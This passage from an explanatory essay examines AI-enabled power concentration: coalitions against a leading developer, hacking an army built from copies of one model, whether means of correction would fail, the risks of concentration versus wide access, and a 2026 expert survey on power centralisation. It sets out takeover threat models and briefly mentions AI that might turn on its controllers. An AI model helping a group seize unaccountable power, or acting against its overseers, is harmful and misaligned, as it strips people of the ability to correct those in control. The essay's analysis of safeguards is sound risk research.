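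Other countries and companies could also join forces against a leader. Nearly everyone, including most people who are powerful today, would lose if one group took control, which 80,000 Hours considers a major reason for optimism. A leading AI developer depends on others for chips, energy and customers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend keeping data centres and the semiconductor supply chain spread across democratic countries. But a coalition's members would have to notice the danger in time, and the leader could offer some of them a share of the gains. In RAND's simulations of a decisive economic advantage, even a rival's strongest restrictions seldom prevented extreme dominance when the leader's technology reinforced itself.

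Resistance could also be dangerous. If the United States were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage, China might use force while it still could, and the United States might do the same if China were about to gain one. A coalition could therefore prevent permanent concentration but cause a war in the process.

Many regimes have collapsed because their own supporters turned on them. Loyal AI systems would remove some of the usual causes, such as unpaid soldiers and quarrels over succession, but they would bring new ones. An army of copies of one model shares that model's flaws, so a single successful hack could turn all of it against its owner. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that this makes a cyber-attack especially attractive, because the attacker gains the army as well as depriving the enemy of it. Using several different models would reduce this danger, but the regime would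 then have to prevent any one of them from dominating the others. Someone would also need the authority to update the models, and a struggle over that authority could be as bitter as any over succession.

According to 80,000 Hours, people may also be less inclined to use AI to seize power if they suspect that it is misaligned and might turn on them. Progress on alignment would therefore remove one obstacle to permanent rule, while making AI safer in other respects.

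### Whether the means of correction would fail

Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment. They accept that surveillance, persuasion and automated decisions can give a few actors great influence, but say that anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent also has to explain why every realistic means of correction would fail.

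Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish how much influence people have now, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that people will keep their influence or eventually regain it. A country under military occupation might score 0.1 on current influence but have a 90 percent chance of regaining it. A wealthy democracy that had handed nearly all its decisions to automated systems might still score 0.6 but have only a 30 percent chance of keeping or regaining its influence. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no calibrated scale. Market shares and the distribution of income are some evidence of current influence but very little evidence of whether people could recover it.

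People can delegate work to AI and stay in control by keeping the right to change its goals, replace the system or appeal against its decisions. The danger begins when they can no longer use these rights in practice, perhaps because no other supplier could run the power grid or nobody understands the system well enough to challenge it. This could happen gradually, without any single decision looking dangerous. A government could watch for it by regularly switching an essential service to a backup supplier, or by checking whether officials ever overrule an AI system's recommendation.

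The objection is sound against anyone who infers permanence from a large market share or a fast-growing lead. It is less effective against Finnveden and colleagues, who explain how an institution could suppress every means of correction, though only once it is dominant. Waiting for proof would also be unwise, because a society could show that it had lost the ability to correct a regime only by trying and failing many times, and by then the proof would be of little use.

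### Concentration or wide access

Preventing concentration also has risks, because some AI capabilities may be dangerous if many organisations have them. Suppose each organisation with a certain capability independently has a 0.1 percent chance per year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk of a catastrophe is then about 1 percent with 10 such organisations and 63 percent with 1,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that rapid progress could make engineered pathogens cheaper and easier to produce, and that attacking with swarms of small drones currently costs much less than defending against them.

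A single AI developer would also have no competitor to race against, so it could spend more time on safety. A world with one dominant power would have no wars between great powers. 80,000 Hours takes these benefits seriously but doubts that they justify concentration. Regulation, international agreements and better defences could reduce the same dangers, and the struggle to become the single winner could make all the contenders more reckless.

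The calculation above leaves out defence. Wide access would also let more people develop vaccines, detect outbreaks and repair insecure software, which could lower each organisation's chance of causing a catastrophe. This helps most where defenders can act before or soon after an attack, and least against a weapon that spreads faster than anyone can respond. The safer choice may therefore differ between capabilities, since neither concentration nor wider diffusion is automatically safe (Sienicki and Sienicki). A government could restrict help with designing pathogens while leaving general models for coding, research and business widely available.

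Enforcing any such policy could require a powerful authority. An agency that can inspect every large data centre and block dangerous models could stop a company from seizing power, but its officials could misuse the knowledge and control they gained. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that stronger government oversight may simply move the risk from executives to officials. MacAskill and Moorhouse think countries might agree to stronger global governance to manage rapid technological change. A world authority with automated enforcement would closely resemble the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe.

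Dividing the authority would make it less dangerous. Where wide release would be unsafe, 80,000 Hours proposes giving several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors, access to the best AI. A law could also require two separate agencies to approve any use of emergency powers, and could set those powers to expire unless legislators renewed them. These safeguards would slow the authority down, which could do harm in a real emergency, but they would make it possible to correct the authority's mistakes. Correction would be much harder to arrange once the authority controlled every advanced model.

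### A survey of AI risk experts

Nobody can measure these dangers directly, so researchers have asked experts to estimate them. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

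The experts considered 24 risks. For each one in which they claimed expertise, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would take no new measures, and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones. Of the 272 experts, 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. The most severe risks without new measures were:

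| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much. The experts rated dangerous capabilities and weapons about as highly as concentrated power, so they evidently took both sides of the dilemma seriously. When all the experts could name three top concerns from the whole list, 23.5 percent included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent.

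New measures lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralisation to 11 percent. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell more, from about 17 percent to 7. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are also best placed to capture its benefits.

The 18 percent covers more than the chance of permanent rule by a few. The category also included unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". One participant supported a severity rating by citing the ten largest companies' 38 percent share of the S&P 500 stock index, while another worried that big firms would force new AI laboratories into distressed sales. Both are legitimate concerns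 about concentration, but they have little to do with automated armies or stored values.

Individual experts' answers also varied widely around the average. Saeri and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 percent, which describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of answers. Experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

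The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general, because some participants volunteered and each rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. Repeated rounds can clear up misunderstandings but cannot correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

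The panel's forecasts ran only to September 2030, so even perfectly calibrated ones could not have settled whether concentrated capability would become permanent. To study that question, researchers would ask experts to forecast each step of the argument separately, several decades ahead. They would also ask which means of correction the experts expected to survive, since someone who thinks an AI company will become enormously powerful may still expect voters, rivals or its own staff to take that power away.
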